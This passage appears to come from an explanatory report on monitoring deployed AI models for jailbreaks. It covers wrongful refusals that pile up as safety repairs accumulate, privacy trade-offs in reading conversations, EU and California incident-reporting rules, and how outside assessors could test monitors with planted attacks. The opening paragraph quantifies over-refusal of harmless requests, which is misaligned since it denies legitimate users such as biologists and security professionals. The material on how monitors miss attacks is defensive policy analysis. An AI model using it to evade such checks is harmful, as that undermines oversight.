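Even a successful repair can harm honest users. Suppose a provider makes 20 repairs in a year and each wrongly blocks a different 0.05% of harmless requests. Together they block 1%, or 100,000 of every 10 million harmless requests. Each repair adds so few wrongful blocks that a provider checking them one at a time may not notice the total. The provider can avoid the increase by holding the overall refusal rate constant, as Peng and colleagues did for their best method, but the filter may then let through attacks that a stricter setting would have blocked. Most of the harm falls on biologists and security professionals, because their ordinary questions resemble the attacks.

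### The privacy objection

Monitoring requires software, and sometimes people, to read conversations that users may consider private, such as those about their illnesses, debts and divorces. Attackers are rare, so nearly all the users whose conversations the software reads are innocent, and so are many of those whose conversations reach a human reviewer. Stored conversations can leak, and courts can demand them. Some users who know this will avoid asking about sensitive subjects, even when the answer would help them.

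Defenders of monitoring can reply that staff see very little of this material. In the earlier example, two automatic stages reduced 10 million conversations to about 180 for a person to read. This is a good answer to people who worry about curious employees, but a weaker one to people who object to surveillance itself, because software still scans all 10 million conversations and flags those that look suspicious.

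A provider can also delete most conversations quickly and keep only those that triggered an alert. This reduces the damage from a leak but makes it harder to investigate a new attack. If a jailbreak has been in steady use for 90 days and the provider keeps ordinary logs for 30, its staff can search only the most recent third of the cases. The deleted logs matter most when the live monitors missed the attack, because those conversations triggered no alert and were deleted with the rest.

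The best reply is probably to limit the subjects a provider looks for. The case for reading everyone's conversations is strong if the aim is to stop someone from making a biological weapon, but much weaker if it is to find people who ask for rude jokes. A provider that can find questions about dangerous viruses could also use the same system to find criticism of a government, so users need some assurance that it won't add subjects without telling them.

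OpenAI says in its usage policies that it monitors and enforces them with "privacy safeguards" and "clear review processes". To judge how well these measures protect people, a user would want to know how many conversations staff read, how many of those turned out to be innocent, and how long the company keeps them. A provider could publish these figures without telling attackers much about how its filters work.

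### What official rules ask for after release

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. These companies must test their models with attacks, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies a more detailed way to show that they comply.

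OpenAI (2026) announced in May that it had written the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The document covers risk assessment, incident response and reports on models. Unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it depends on legal thresholds for computing power. These thresholds are easy to apply, but they can miss a smaller model that becomes dangerous through better training.

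According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes what a model can do or if a new integration increases the risk. Automated monitors, employees and users can flag a possible incident for investigation. A review twice a year is reasonable for a written report, but a jailbreak can spread in days, so the incident process matters more for stopping attackers.

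California's law, as passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Both this law and the EU act mostly cover severe outcomes. The EU act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone has used it would usually fall outside that definition. A company could therefore meet its reporting duties without revealing much to the public about how often people get past its safeguards. The EU act also sets no minimum share of attacks that a company's monitors must catch.

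The US standards agency NIST has so far described the problem without setting requirements. In March 2026, CAISI, which is part of NIST, published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six categories. One is security, which covers whether a system is safe from attacks and misuse, and others cover matters such as reliability and legal compliance.

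Rao and colleagues call best practices and validated methods for monitoring "nascent". They list open questions that a company would have to answer before it could claim to monitor well, including how often to check a system and how much to rely on people rather than software. They also report that companies share too little information about incidents. A White House memorandum requires federal agencies to monitor AI continuously, but it concerns the government's own use of AI. A private developer can use Rao and colleagues' report to organise its work, but it can't prove that its monitoring is adequate by following the report.

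### What an outsider can verify

Anyone with an account can check whether a published jailbreak still works and whether a product blocks particular harmless questions. An outsider who repeated the same tests every day could also measure how long a company takes to fix a weakness after it becomes public. Other people could easily reproduce the results, at least until the company changed the product again. But a tester who keeps trying jailbreaks without permission may lose the account.

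Other researchers can also check the 2024 repair experiment, because Peng and colleagues released their attacks, defences and evaluation code. A new study could run the same repair on a current model and then let people attack the result, a step the original experiment left out.

Checking claims about live monitoring requires access to the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November 2026 that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. They work in a secure environment on site and can talk to employees. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, including periods for responsible disclosure. Such periods normally give a company time to fix a weakness before anyone describes it in public. Assessors who work under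 a company's protocols are less independent than those who run public tests, though some delay is reasonable when a report might show attackers how to avoid detection.

Assessors with this kind of access could send disguised attacks through the live system without warning the people who review alerts. If they sent 100 and the monitors caught them all, the rule of three would put the miss rate for attacks of that type below 3%. The assessors could also read a random sample of alerts to measure false alarms, and check timestamps from past incidents to see how long each response took. Like any static test, the planted attacks would provide little evidence about methods the assessors hadn't thought of.

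Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page links to a dataset for independent research on how people use Claude. Such data can help outsiders study ordinary use, but outsiders can't use them to count the attackers a monitor missed unless someone has already identified those attackers by other means. Deterrence is even harder to verify, because people who decide not to try because of the risk of a ban leave no record in the logs for the company or an assessor to count.
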